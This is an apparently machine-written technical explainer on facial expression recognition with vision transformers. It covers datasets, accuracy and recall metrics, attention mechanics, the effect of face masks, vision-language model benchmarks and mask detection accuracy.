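# Reading facial expressions behind masks with vision transformers: accuracy, differences between groups, and use in surveillance

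## What expression recognition systems do and how they are scored

Facial expression recognition (FER) software labels the expression on a face in a photograph or video frame. A typical system returns one word, such as "happy" or "angry", and a confidence score. Most systems choose among seven labels: neutral, happy, sad, surprise, fear, disgust and anger. All but neutral come from the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who held that people everywhere recognise these six basic emotions from the face. Some systems add contempt as an eighth label. Uses include driver monitoring, health care, teaching, advertising and security cameras.

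An expression label describes the face and does not specify what the person feels. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term FER for reading the displayed expression and uses "facial affect recognition" for inferring a hidden state such as felt emotion, pain or depression. An FER system therefore learns the apparent expression, meaning what onlookers say a face shows. How well that matches felt emotion is a separate dispute, which matters most for surveillance and workplace uses.

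### From photograph to label

The software has to find a face before it can classify the expression. *Facial Expression Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the usual preparation. A detector draws a box around the face, and a second program marks landmarks such as the eyes and mouth corners. The software then shifts and rotates the image to align the landmarks with reference positions, and finally evens out the lighting. Real systems often do less. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five publicly released models and prepared every photograph the same way. The software found the face with a standard detector from the free OpenCV library, used the positions of the eyes to level it, cropped a square and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels.

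How tightly a face is cropped can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Wang loosened the crop by up to 0.3 of the detected box, which lets in more of the surroundings, and scored all five models again. Three of them were trained on RAF-DB, a collection of internet photographs with tight crops. Their accuracy on young adults' faces fell by 26, 34 and 44 percentage points, and two of the three no longer recognised a single happy face. The accuracy of the two models trained on AffectNet, another internet collection, changed by about 5 points. A working system will therefore probably need retesting if its face detector is replaced.

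The classifier then turns the cropped image into one raw score $x_i$ for each label, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Suppose the score is 3 for happy, 2 for neutral and 0 for each of the other five labels. Softmax gives happy 62%, neutral 23% and the rest 3% each, and the system reports "happy" with 62% confidence. The formula does not ensure that such answers are right 62% of the time. A seven-label classifier must also return one of its labels even when none of them fits. AffectNet's annotators put 35,322 images in a category for faces that looked sleepy, bored, ashamed or otherwise outside the list.

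For much of the past decade, the classifier was usually a convolutional network (CNN). A CNN slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so the output is high where the local pattern fits the filter, for example along the edge of a lip. Further layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, and pooling layers keep only the strongest value in each small area, so later filters cover more and more of the face. The last layers combine the results into the raw scores. Training adjusts the weights over many images to raise the probability of the label that annotators chose.

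Older systems relied on features that engineers had designed, such as counts of edge directions. CNNs took the first three places in a 2013 contest described in *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013). The winner reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for the best entry with hand-designed features, so the early advantage of CNNs was modest. Many current systems use vision transformers, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the face.

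### The image collections and their labels

The early collections, such as JAFFE (Japanese Female Facial Expression), came from laboratories where people posed. The best known is CK+, which Lucey, Cohn and colleagues (2010) introduced in *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)*. According to Papers With Code 2's *CK+* page, it holds 593 video sequences of 123 people, each moving from a neutral face to a peak expression. Posing produces clean images, but the labels may not match the faces. The abstract of *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)* lists this as a limitation of the original Cohn-Kanade set, whose emotion labels recorded the expression the experimenters had requested rather than the one the person made.

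Models trained on posed faces also do badly on ordinary ones. In *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*, Li, Deng and Du (2017) trained a simple classifier on CK+ and tested it on RAF-DB, their own collection of images from the internet, using the six emotions without neutral. Its accuracy averaged 39%. When they trained on a similar number of RAF-DB images and tested on CK+, accuracy was 62%.

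Internet photographs are varied, but nobody knows what the people in them felt. *RAF-AU Database* (2020) therefore concludes that onlookers' judgement is the most suitable source of labels available. The three big internet collections differ greatly in how they gather that judgement.

- FER-2013, the set built for the 2013 contest, started from Google image searches on 184 emotion words such as "blissful" and "enraged". The search word supplied the label, and human checkers threw out images where it was wrong. The pictures are grey and tiny, 48 by 48 pixels. In a small experiment by Goodfellow, people matched the labels only about 65% of the time.
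- RAF-DB uses photographs from Flickr. Li and colleagues gave 315 students and university staff an hour's tutorial and asked them to pick the most apparent of seven expressions, with about 40 people judging each face. An algorithm then estimated how reliable each annotator was and weighted the votes accordingly.
- AffectNet is far larger. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017), in *AffectNet*, hired 12 annotators, and for most images a single person's opinion is the label.

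To check labels that had each come from a single annotator, Mollahosseini and colleagues had two annotators label 36,000 of the images independently. The two agreed on 60.7%. These double-labelled images became the test set. Where the annotators disagreed, the researchers used the label that matched the original search word, and if neither matched, they picked one at random. The paper's percentages imply that about 28% of the test labels were picked this way. A model cannot predict random choices, so a perfect score on this test set would suggest that something had gone wrong.

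Scores on RAF-DB are much higher, partly because of how the images were selected. The usual benchmark contains only the 15,339 images, out of 29,672, for which exactly one expression received more than a seventh of the weighted votes. It excludes faces that people saw as a mixture of expressions, such as sadness and anger.

For *FACES*, Lindenberger, Ebner and Riediger (2010) recruited people through a model agency, coached them in each expression and photographed them in a studio under fixed lighting. The final set has 171 people in three age groups, with two photographs of each person for each of six expressions. *An Adult Developmental Approach to Perceived Facial Attractiveness and Distinctiveness* explains that surprise was left out because people often confuse it with fear. The team kept only pictures that two raters both judged to show one expression strongly, so these faces will be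 easier to read than those on a station camera.

| Collection | Type of face | Size | Labels | Demographic information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ | Posed, laboratory video | 593 sequences, 123 people | 7 emotion categories | Ages 18 to 50 |
| FER-2013 | Internet, grey, very small | 35,887 images | The usual 7 | None |
| RAF-DB | Internet (Flickr) | 29,672 images, of which 15,339 carry a single label | The usual 7, plus compound expressions | Gender, five age ranges and race, judged by hand |
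| AffectNet | Internet (three search engines) | About 450,000 hand-labelled images | The usual 7, plus contempt | No age labels |
| FACES | Posed, studio | 2,052 images, 171 people | 6 (no surprise) | Age and gender, recorded at the session |

AffectNet has fewer images with expression labels than its headline size suggests. Nearly 89,000 of the hand-labelled images contain no usable face. Excluding these and the images labelled "uncertain" or "none" leaves about 319,000 with one of the eight expression labels.

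The demographic information in the last column of the table limits what researchers can test. RAF-DB's demographic labels are judgements from appearance, and the people in it are 77% Caucasian, 15% Asian and 8% African-American. FACES has true ages, but everyone in it is Caucasian, so it cannot show differences between races. For the other collections, researchers use software to assign the labels. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) used a program called DeepFace to guess age, gender and race in four internet collections, so some faces will have been put in the wrong group.

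### Accuracy, recall and the confusion matrix

Accuracy is the share of all test faces that the system labels correctly. Recall is the same share calculated separately for each true label. For example, recall for fear is the share of faces annotators called fearful that the system also called fearful. A confusion matrix shows both measures and which wrong labels the system gave. Here is an invented one for 100 faces and three labels.

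| True label | Labelled happy | Labelled surprise | Labelled fear | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy (60 faces) | 58 | 2 | 0 | 97% |
| Surprise (30 faces) | 2 | 27 | 1 | 90% |
| Fear (10 faces) | 1 | 7 | 2 | 20% |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 87, so accuracy is 87%. Yet the system misses eight of the ten fearful faces, labeling most of them as surprised. Accuracy stays high because so few of the faces are fearful.

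Real test sets are at least as lopsided, because people mostly publish pictures of themselves smiling. Hosseini and colleagues found that happy and neutral faces dominated all four collections they compared, while fearful and disgusted faces were scarce. *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in Read-world Conditions* (2019) lists 3,068 faces in the RAF-DB test set, of which 1,185 are happy, 160 disgusted and 74 fearful. A model that got every fearful and disgusted face wrong and every other face right would score 2,834 out of 3,068, or 92.4%. Two strong recent models, QCS and POSTER++, have published accuracies of 92.5% and 92.2% on this collection. There is no reason to think that either fails this way, but accuracy alone could not rule it out.

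The simplest remedy is to average the recalls, giving each label equal weight. The imaginary model's score then drops to 71%. Papers often call this figure unweighted average recall (UAR) and may report it alongside weighted average recall (WAR), which is the same as ordinary accuracy.

Mollahosseini and colleagues trained a CNN on AffectNet's uneven mix of labels, and it scored 72% on a test set with a similar mix. When they evened out the labels in the test set, the same model scored 54%. They then trained another version that penalised mistakes on rare labels more heavily, and it scored 63% on the balanced test set and 64% on the original mix. A buyer who looked only at the usual accuracy figure would pick the first model, which would be the wrong choice if the system were meant to detect fear. They also tested a commercial Microsoft product on the same images, and it recognised 94% of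 neutral faces but only 25% of fearful and 27% of disgusted ones.

The confusion matrix shows which expressions the model mixes up, which an average score cannot. The version trained with extra weight on rare labels mislabelled 13.5% of fearful faces as surprised and 18.9% of surprised faces as fearful. AffectNet's human annotators disagreed over the same pair at similar rates, about 14% to 15%. Some of what is counted as model error here probably comes from faces that people do not label consistently either.

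Even a balanced score measures performance only on the collection it came from. The published scores for QCS are 92.5% when trained and tested on RAF-DB and 67.9% when trained and tested on the seven-label version of AffectNet. When Wang ran both versions on the FACES photographs of young adults, the order reversed, with the RAF-DB version scoring 77.7% and the AffectNet version 92.0%. A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on a new camera with new people, and a test on images from the intended setting is better evidence.

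### Why masks became a problem in 2020

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, developers had little reason to worry about covered mouths. When Mollahosseini and colleagues ran Microsoft's face-analysis software on 50,000 random AffectNet images, it detected a covered mouth in 1.08% of them. Models trained on such images had almost no chance to learn to read expressions without the lower face. From 2020, large numbers of people began wearing masks in shops, hospitals and stations, where cameras are common.

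A face mask covers some of the most useful evidence of expression. It hides the raised mouth corners of a happy face and much of the wrinkled nose of disgust, but leaves the raised eyebrows of surprise visible. Masks should therefore reduce accuracy more for some expressions than for others, and these differences will tend to be lost in the overall accuracy figure. In a CNN, filters that would respond to lips and cheeks respond instead to the mask's fabric, folds and straps, and later layers combine those responses with responses to the eyes and brows.

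Masks can also cause errors before classification. RAF-DB comes with five hand-placed landmarks per face: the centres of the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. A mask hides three of the five, so software that aligns faces by these points has to estimate where most of them are. Levelling the face by the eyes alone, as Wang did, avoids this problem, provided the detector finds the masked face. The softmax output doesn't reveal that part of the face is missing, since its seven probabilities add up to 100% either way.

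## How a vision transformer labels an expression

A vision transformer (ViT) takes the same cropped face as a CNN and produces the same kind of raw scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. A CNN needs many layers before one filter covers both an eyebrow and a mouth corner, whereas a ViT can combine information from any two parts of the face in its first layer. It calculates the weight of each part from the picture itself, so it can give a masked area very little weight, but whether it does depends on its training.

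### From patches to a label

A typical ViT takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, arranged in 14 rows of 14. On a tightly cropped face, a patch is roughly a third as wide as an eye. Each patch contains 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the model receives it as a list of 768 numbers.

The first step, linear embedding, multiplies this list by a matrix of learned weights to produce a vector called a token. *Emotion Separation and Recognition from a Facial Expression* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2022) used three standard sizes of ViT, each with 12 layers. The smallest has tokens of 192 numbers and about 5 million weights in total, and the largest has tokens of 768 numbers and about 85 million weights.

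The model then adds a position code to each token. This code is a vector that depends only on where the patch sits in the grid. The later steps don't depend on token order, so without position codes a face with its patches shuffled would get the same label as the original. The model also uses a class token alongside the 196 patch tokens. The class token starts with the same learned values for every picture and collects information from the patches for the final decision.

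The tokens exchange information through self-attention. For every token, the model computes three new vectors, the query, the key and the value, by multiplying the token by three learned matrices. Queries and keys serve only to set the weights, while the values carry the information that moves between tokens. To update one token, the model takes the dot product of its query with every token's key, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. It divides these scores by the square root of $d$, the length of the query, and applies softmax so that the resulting weights add up to 1. The output is the average of all the values with those weights. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer with Attentive Pooling for Robust Facial Expression Recognition*, give the usual formula for all tokens at once:

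$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables with one row per token. Without the division, longer vectors would tend to produce larger scores, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one or two patches. The relative weights depend only on the differences between scores, so an eyebrow patch that scores 2 higher than a cheek patch gets $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as much weight.

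Each layer runs this calculation in several parallel heads. Every head has its own three matrices, so one head can give most weight to the brows while another gives most weight to the mouth. The largest of the three models above has 12 heads, each with queries of 64 numbers. The layer joins the heads' outputs, adds them to each token's previous contents and passes each token through the layer's own small network. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the class token into one raw score per expression, usually without using the other tokens.

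### What a mask does to the weights

Suppose a face mask covers the bottom 6 of the 14 rows. That is 84 of the 196 patches, or 43%. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all visible patches have one score against the class token's query and all masked patches another, and leave out the weight that the class token gives to itself. If the visible patches score $\Delta$ higher after the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the share of the weight that falls on the mask is:

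$$\frac{84}{84 + 112\,e^{\Delta}}$$

| Score of visible patches relative to masked ones | Share of the class token's weight on the mask |
|---|---|
| 1 lower | 67% |
| Equal | 43% |
| 1 higher | 22% |
| 2 higher | 9% |
| 3 higher | 4% |

A modest difference in scores is therefore enough to remove most of the mask's direct contribution. But the scores come from matrices learned from the training images. If hardly any of those images showed a mask, training would have done little to lower the scores of fabric. Position codes tell the model which patches lie where the mouth usually is, and those patches are among the most useful on uncovered faces, so a model trained on such faces may even give them high scores whether they contain lips or cloth. Xue and colleagues say that transformer modules trained on small expression collections are prone to focusing on background and covered areas by mistake.

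A low attention weight on the mask patches in the last layer is only weak evidence that the mask had little influence on the label. By that layer the tokens have exchanged information many times, and the token that began as an eyebrow patch may contain a good deal of information from the mask. To keep the mask's influence small, the model has to give it little weight in every layer, when updating the patch tokens as well as the class token. Many papers print maps of the last layer's attention as evidence of what a model uses, but these maps don't show whether the mask had little weight throughout.

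### Pretraining matters more than the attention layers

A ViT has no built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, so it needs more training images than a CNN to learn what a face looks like. RAF-DB, a dataset of labelled facial expressions, has only 12,271 training images. Most designs from the past five years try to work around this shortage.

The most common solution is a hybrid model, in which a CNN trained on another task extracts the features and attention layers combine them. Xue and colleagues tested how much pretraining each part contributed. With no pretraining, their hybrid reached 81.6% accuracy on RAF-DB. It reached 90.8% when only the CNN had been pretrained, on recognising people's identities from photographs. Pretraining only the transformer, on the general image collection ImageNet, gave 78.9%, which is lower than with no pretraining. Pretraining both parts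 gave 92.0%, so pretraining the CNN on faces accounted for about nine of the ten points gained.

The identity photographs used for pretraining usually come from MS-Celeb-1M. Li, Nie and colleagues noted in 2022 that its publishers had retracted the collection and that nobody should use it. Many leading models, including one of the most accurate from 2026, still start from weights trained on it. Buyers should ask which images a product was pretrained on, because the headline description often leaves this out.

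Li, Nie and colleagues trained their model, PF-ViT, without identity data. They first removed random patches from unlabelled AffectNet faces and trained a plain ViT to rebuild the missing pixels. This teaches the model how the parts of a face go together without relying on annotators' opinions. It may also help with rare expressions, since fear, for example, shares some muscle movements with more common ones.

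In the second stage, PF-ViT splits each token into a part for the expression and a part for everything else, such as identity and lighting. The classifier uses only the first part. During training, a generator uses only the second to draw the same person with a neutral "poker face". The model scored 92.1% on RAF-DB, so a plain ViT can match the hybrids if its pretraining suits the task. Patches hidden at random leave some of the lower face in view, unlike a real mask, so learning to rebuild a covered mouth from the visible part of the face may prepare the model only partly for masks.

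### Designs that choose where to look

TransFER, from 2021, was the first transformer design to compete with the best CNNs at recognizing expressions. In this hybrid, several small CNN branches each produce a map of weights over the face. The model drops some of these maps during training so it cannot depend on a single region. It scored 90.9% on RAF-DB.

TransFER multiplies unhelpful features by small weights but still passes them to later layers. Xue and colleagues argued that there was no reason to keep computing with features already known to be noise, so their model, APViT, deletes them through attentive pooling. The CNN produces a 14 by 14 grid of features, and APViT adds up the absolute values at each position and keeps the 160 positions with the highest totals. Each layer in the second half of the transformer then drops the 10% of remaining patch tokens that score lowest against the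 class token, which leaves 105. Accuracy on RAF-DB rose from 91.3% to 92.0%, with 17% less computation. When they multiplied features by small weights instead of deleting them, accuracy was 91.1%.

This kind of selection could just as easily keep a mask as discard it. It keeps positions where the CNN responds strongly, and the edge of a white mask against skin is a strong visual pattern.

POSTER (2023) adds information about the geometry of the face. One stream extracts appearance features from the image, and a second uses a network trained to find facial landmarks. POSTER compares the landmark stream's queries with the image stream's keys, so the positions of the eyes, brows and mouth affect how much weight each image feature gets. It also does the reverse, and repeats the exchange at several scales. Its successor, POSTER++, simplifies the design to save computation and scores about the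 same.

The landmarks seem to help. According to Georgiou and colleagues, removing the landmark stream lowered POSTER's accuracy from 92.1% to 90.5% on RAF-DB and from 67.3% to 65.0% on AffectNet. However, they found no test of whether landmarks help when a model moves to a new collection of images. Moving to masked faces would be a hard case, because the landmark network would have to estimate where the mouth is, and that estimate would then direct attention in the rest of the model.

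Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) object in *LaCoVL-FER* that POSTER uses all landmark features, although not all of them matter for every expression. They compute two sets of weights between the appearance and landmark features. One comes from softmax, which never gives a weight of exactly zero. The other squares the positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, which removes weak matches. A further set of learned weights controls how the model mixes the two for each image.

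Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-FER*, argue that summarising the whole face in the class token too early loses small movements, such as the eyelid movements that separate fear from surprise. They started from DINOv3, a large general-purpose ViT trained on images without expression labels. With the class token alone, it scored 90.3% on RAF-DB. They then divided the 14 by 14 grid into quarters, computed a separate weighted average for each, and used the four results to correct the class token's raw scores. This step raised accuracy by 0.9 points, and the finished model, with several other changes, scored 92.8%.

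Song and colleagues also trained the class token to attend to particular muscles. For each training face, they penalised attention outside the areas associated with its label and rewarded attention inside them. Training can therefore direct attention quite precisely, but for happiness the chosen areas are the cheeks and mouth corners, which a mask would cover. The quarters raise a similar problem. The six-row mask in the example above covers 84 of the 98 patches in the two lower quarters. Each quarter's weights must add up to 1, so the model cannot shift weight from the lower quarters to the eyes. The two lower averages would consist mostly of fabric unless the model had learned to put nearly all their weight on the one visible row. It could also have learned to discount those averages later. Designs made specifically for covered faces deal with this problem more directly.

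### How few patches a model needs

Attention needs much more computation as the number of tokens grows, which matters for software that runs on a camera. For $N$ tokens of length $d$, one layer takes about $12Nd^2 + 2N^2d$ operations. The second term grows with the square of $N$, a common complaint about attention, but it is only about 4% of the total for 196 tokens of 768 numbers. At this size, cutting the number of tokens therefore reduces computation roughly in proportion.

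In *Sparse Attention to Emotion*, Zitouni, Zenakhri and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of tokens in a POSTER-style hybrid. They ranked the tokens by the class token's attention to them, kept the highest-ranked ones and merged the rest into a single token. Accuracy on RAF-DB was 91.2% with 60% of the tokens and 91.1% with 10%. They report that accuracy with the smallest set was about 0.3 points lower than the uncut model's.

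The network processed the whole face before it dropped any tokens, so this result doesn't show that a model can do without 90% of the face. Its CNN and landmark streams had already spread information between neighbouring areas and exchanged it across the face, and the merged token preserved some of what the discarded ones contained. The remaining tokens were mainly around the eyes and mouth. If anything, the experiment suggests that these models rely heavily on a small part of the image, half of which a mask would hide.

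### Accuracy has levelled off

The table gives published accuracy for the designs discussed so far on the usual, largely mask-free test sets. RAF-DB's test set has 3,068 faces, and AffectNet's seven-label version has 3,500, divided equally among the labels. Wang and colleagues list 735 RAF-DB test faces, about a quarter, and 682 faces in AffectNet's validation set that have something in front of them. Both collections date from 2017, so few of these coverings will be face masks.

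| Design | Year | Main addition | RAF-DB | AffectNet, seven labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFER | 2021 | Varied attention maps from CNN branches | 90.9% | 66.2% |
| APViT | 2022 | Deletes weak patches and tokens | 92.0% | 66.9% |
| PF-ViT | 2022 | Rebuilds hidden patches, separates out a neutral face | 92.1% | 67.2% |
| POSTER | 2023 | Landmark stream | 92.1% | 67.3% |
| POSTER++ | 2025 | Simpler version of POSTER | 92.2% | 67.5% |
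| SRE-FER | 2026 | Separate averages for quarters of the face | 92.8% | 67.8% |
| LaCoVL-FER | 2026 | Selective use of landmarks, plus text descriptions | 93.6% | 68.1% |

Most strong models from 2025 and 2026 score between 92% and 93% on RAF-DB and between 67% and 68% on AffectNet. LaCoVL-FER scores somewhat higher, but its figure is the best of five training runs, which is higher than their average would be. Even without adjusting for that, it correctly labels about 50 more test faces than APViT, a model from four years earlier. With a test set of this size, chance differences in which faces are included make a score of 92% uncertain by about a point in either direction, so rankings that depend on a few tenths of a point mean very little.

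The small gains are also uneven across expressions. On RAF-DB, the newer POSTER++ has an overall accuracy 1.3 points higher than TransFER's, but the per-label results that Zitouni and colleagues list show almost the same average recall, 86.0% against 85.9%. The improvement in accuracy came from more common expressions such as neutral and sad. Both models recognised 51 of the 74 fearful faces, and POSTER++ recognised fewer of the 160 disgusted faces, 115 against TransFER's 127.

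Georgiou and colleagues attribute the plateau on AffectNet at least partly to the labels. The best models now score close to 60.7%, the rate at which its annotators agreed with each other. The comparison is loose, because the double-labelled images belong to a test set that is not public, while published scores come from a separate validation set. Still, there is no reason to expect the validation labels to be more consistent. By learning what most people would say, a model can agree with an individual annotator somewhat more often than another person does, but it cannot predict that annotator's quirks.

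Architecture does not explain the remaining differences very well. Georgiou and colleagues collected the three highest scores on each of five still-image benchmarks. CNNs produced eight of these fifteen scores, hybrids produced four, and a single plain transformer produced the other three. A small CNN and a ViT tie at 92.6% on RAF-DB. Because the architectures differ in pretraining and image size, these counts aren't enough to determine which is better, but they give a buyer no reason to prefer a product because it contains a transformer.

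As with QCS, the choice of training collection matters far more than the design. A version of S2D, the ViT in that tie, scored 92.2% on RAF-DB when trained on the same collection but 76.2% when trained on AffectNet. Its score on AffectNet fell from 66.4% to 47.6% when it was trained on RAF-DB instead. These drops are many times larger than the differences between designs in the table.

Expressions are harder still to label in video. *A Two-Stage Dual-Modality Model for Facial Expression Recognition* (Sun and Gao, 2026) describes the winning entry in a 2026 contest to label every frame of ordinary, unposed video. The contest used macro F1, which balances missed faces against false alarms for each label and then averages over the labels. A perfect score is 1. The winning system scored 0.391, just ahead of the runner-up's 0.386 and well above the organisers' baseline of 0.225. It combined the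 soundtrack with a large ViT that Sun and Gao had trained further on AffectNet and RAF-DB. Adding sound raised the score on the validation videos from 0.434 to 0.513, but a camera without a microphone could not make use of this. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but the results suggest that 92% accuracy on selected photographs is a poor guide to performance on a live feed.

### General vision-language models

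The models so far choose from a fixed list because their last layer has one output per label. A more flexible method is to compare the image with text. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and their captions, turns both into vectors and measures how well they match. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FER-former*, used CLIP to train a hybrid to match each face with a sentence such as "this is a face image of [expression]", alongside the ordinary labels. This added 0.9 points on RAF-DB. LaCoVL-FER also adjusts the text vectors to suit each face.

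A general vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. An image encoder, often a ViT, turns the picture into tokens, and a language model uses them to write the answer. The model doesn't need to be trained on expression labels first, so it appeals to developers who want emotion labels without collecting data.

Without that training, these models have done much worse than specialised ones on the standard benchmarks. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on about 11,000 images, with a list of permitted labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall accuracy, 61.6%. The highest score by any of the models was 78.7% on RAF-DB and 50.5% on AffectNet with eight labels. Like the specialised models, they did well on happy faces and poorly on fearful ones, and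 most almost never recognised contempt.

The oddest result was that GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored only about 23% overall, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to both models' tendency to answer "neutral" when a face was blurry. On AffectNet, GPT-4o scored 12.7%, while giving the same answer for every image would have scored 12.5%. This probably reflects the test procedure more than what the model can see. In *Reading Smiles* (2025), GPT-4o had the highest score of all the models tested on a subset of AffectNet, although its prompt was more detailed than the others' and also asked about features such as eyebrow position. GPT-4V, an older model, scored 75.8% on RAF-DB in the comparison published in *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025).

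A model's measured accuracy also depends on how the tester reads its answers. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) re-examined a benchmark of 40 fine-grained emotions, whose makers had concluded that vision-language models did not reliably beat guessing. The benchmark had required models to write their ratings as text, and one of its prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face. Reading the answers differently raised the models' scores from below the level of agreement among experts to above it. That is a low bar, since the experts agreed little on most of the 40 categories, but it shows that a poor score can result from how a test collects answers.

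Tests on video from 2026 gave similar results to those on photographs. *Chehre* (2026) tested how well several models label the expressions in 2,111 clips. Accuracy was low for all of them, with Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly ahead of the newer GPT-5.6-Terra, which ran with its reasoning switched off. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026) reports that some answers marked wrong in such tests match what a minority of the human raters chose. It also reports that one model, after training on expression labels, gave no usable answer for 31 of 11,697 videos, a failure that fixed-list classifiers don't have. This is rare, but a system that runs continuously needs a rule for handling it.

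Extra training narrows the gap. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 360,000 questions about faces, and it outscored both Gemini 2.5 Pro and a general model ten times its size. Most of the general models in these tests have newer successors, so their scores may understate what such models can do now. *Reading Smiles* points out that AffectNet's photographs may also have been in the models' training data, which could have raised their scores. The photographs come from the open internet, and the developers do not publish full lists of what they train on. Testing on new images avoids this problem, provided the developer fixes the prompt and model version in advance.

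## Detecting whether a mask is worn

An expression model's output doesn't show whether part of the face is covered, so a system that should treat masked faces differently needs a separate check for masks. If the check detects a mask, the system could withhold the expression label or pass the face to a model trained on covered faces.

A mask classifier takes a cropped face and returns "mask" or "no mask". Some image collections add a third label for masks worn incorrectly. This helps an FER system because a mask pulled down to the chin leaves the mouth visible, while one that has slipped off the nose still hides it. With only two labels, the developer has to choose one for such faces, and two products may label the same face differently.

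Detecting a mask is much easier than reading expressions. A mask is large, has sharp edges, and sits in a predictable place. People rarely disagree about whether a clear photograph shows a mask, so the training labels are much more consistent than those for expressions.

### One network for both tasks

*Cross-Task Multi-Branch Vision Transformer for Facial Expression and Mask Wearing Classification* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a single network that classifies both facial expression and whether a mask is worn. Its first half is an existing design called CrossViT, which processes the face at two patch sizes. The large-patch branch uses the usual patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The small-patch branch uses patches of 12 by 12 pixels, which gives it well over 300 patches instead of 196 and keeps finer detail. To limit computation, the small-patch branch has shorter tokens and fewer layers.

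The two branches exchange information three times through cross-attention, in which the class token of one branch supplies the query and the other branch's patch tokens supply the keys and values. The updated class token then returns to its own branch. Comparing one query with a few hundred keys takes far less computation than comparing every token with every other.

The second half of the network copies the small-patch branch's output into two new branches, one for expression and one for masks. Each has its own layers, but the two exchange information through cross-attention, so the expression branch can use features that indicate fabric. The large-patch branch skips this stage. The network combines its class token with that of each new branch just before computing the final scores.

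For the last exchange between the expression and mask branches, Zhu and colleagues replaced the dot product with additive attention, an older way of scoring a query $q$ against a key $k$:

$$\text{score}(q,k) = v^{T}\tanh\left(W[q;k]\right)$$

The network concatenates the query and key vectors and multiplies the result by a learned matrix $W$. It then applies tanh, which maps each number to between −1 and 1, and takes a weighted sum using a learned vector $v$ to get a score. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Unlike a dot product, this small network can learn relationships between query and key other than how similar their directions are.

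The complete network has 125.8 million weights and needs 24.6 billion operations per image. Two separate CrossViT models, one per task, would have 209.4 million weights and need 42.4 billion operations, so combining the tasks reduces both figures by about 40%.

That saving mostly disappears when the joint network is compared with a more sensible pair of models. ResNet50, a standard CNN, also did well on masks in the same paper. It has about 26 million weights and needs about 4 billion operations (the paper's table swaps these two figures). One CrossViT for expressions and a ResNet50 for masks would together have about 130 million weights and need about 25.5 billion operations, close to the joint network's totals. Two separate models are also easier to retrain or replace.

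The case for combining mask detection and expression recognition depends on whether each task helps the other. Zhu and colleagues tested the second half of their network by removing it and taking the labels directly from the first half. Expression accuracy fell from 77.0% to 74.9% on CK+ faces, about half of which had synthetic masks, and from 70.6% to 68.6% on a masked version of JAFFE. The second half seems to help, but removing it also removed 21 million weights, so some of the loss could come from having a smaller network. Keeping both branches and blocking only the exchange between them would have separated the two explanations. The test also left out mask accuracy, so it gives no evidence that learning expressions improves mask detection.

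The evidence for additive attention is weaker still. Going back to the dot product lowered accuracy by 0.13 points on CK+, or about 2 of 1,508 test images. On JAFFE the difference was 0.26 points, or less than one of its 213 photographs.

### How accurate mask classifiers are

For the mask task, Zhu and colleagues used 1,415 images from two merged collections of real masks, the Medical Masks Dataset and the Face Mask Dataset. The first model in the table is a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that fits a boundary between two classes.

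| Model | Type | Mask accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | Support vector machine | 85.3% |
| VGG19 | CNN | 94.6% |
| ResNet50 | CNN | 96.8% |
| ViT | Plain vision transformer | 97.7% |
| Joint network | Expression and mask together | 97.9% |

The joint network leads the plain ViT by 0.19 percentage points, which would be about 3 images if the test had covered all 1,415. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many images they held out for testing, but if it was a fifth, the lead would be less than one image. This test therefore shows no meaningful difference between the two models. Even ResNet50 is at most about 17 images behind.

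These accuracies should also be compared with the accuracy of always answering "mask". *Bias-Aware Face Mask Detection Dataset* (Kantarcı, Ofli and colleagues, 2022) lists 3,232 masked faces among the 4,072 in the Face Mask Dataset, so that answer would be right for 79% of them. If the merged collection has a similar mix, the SVM's 85% is only about six percentage points better.

The mix of masked and uncovered faces also matters in use, because most people in most places no longer wear masks. Suppose 200 of 10,000 passers-by wear one, and a classifier correctly identifies 97.9% of both masked and uncovered faces. It will correctly flag 196 masks and wrongly flag 206 uncovered faces, so more than half of its mask reports will be false. A buyer should ask for the recall on masked and uncovered faces separately and work out the share of false mask reports to expect at the intended site.

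The expression photographs and the mask photographs came from different collections, so Zhu and colleagues have no result for how often the network gets both labels right on the same face.

### Finding masked faces in a scene

A classifier that starts from a cropped face depends on an earlier face detector to find the face. Many mask detectors instead process the whole picture, drawing a box around each face and labelling it in one step. They usually use YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast object detectors. Testers usually count a box as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. They then calculate mean average precision, which is 100 for a perfect detector and falls when a detector misses faces or draws false boxes.

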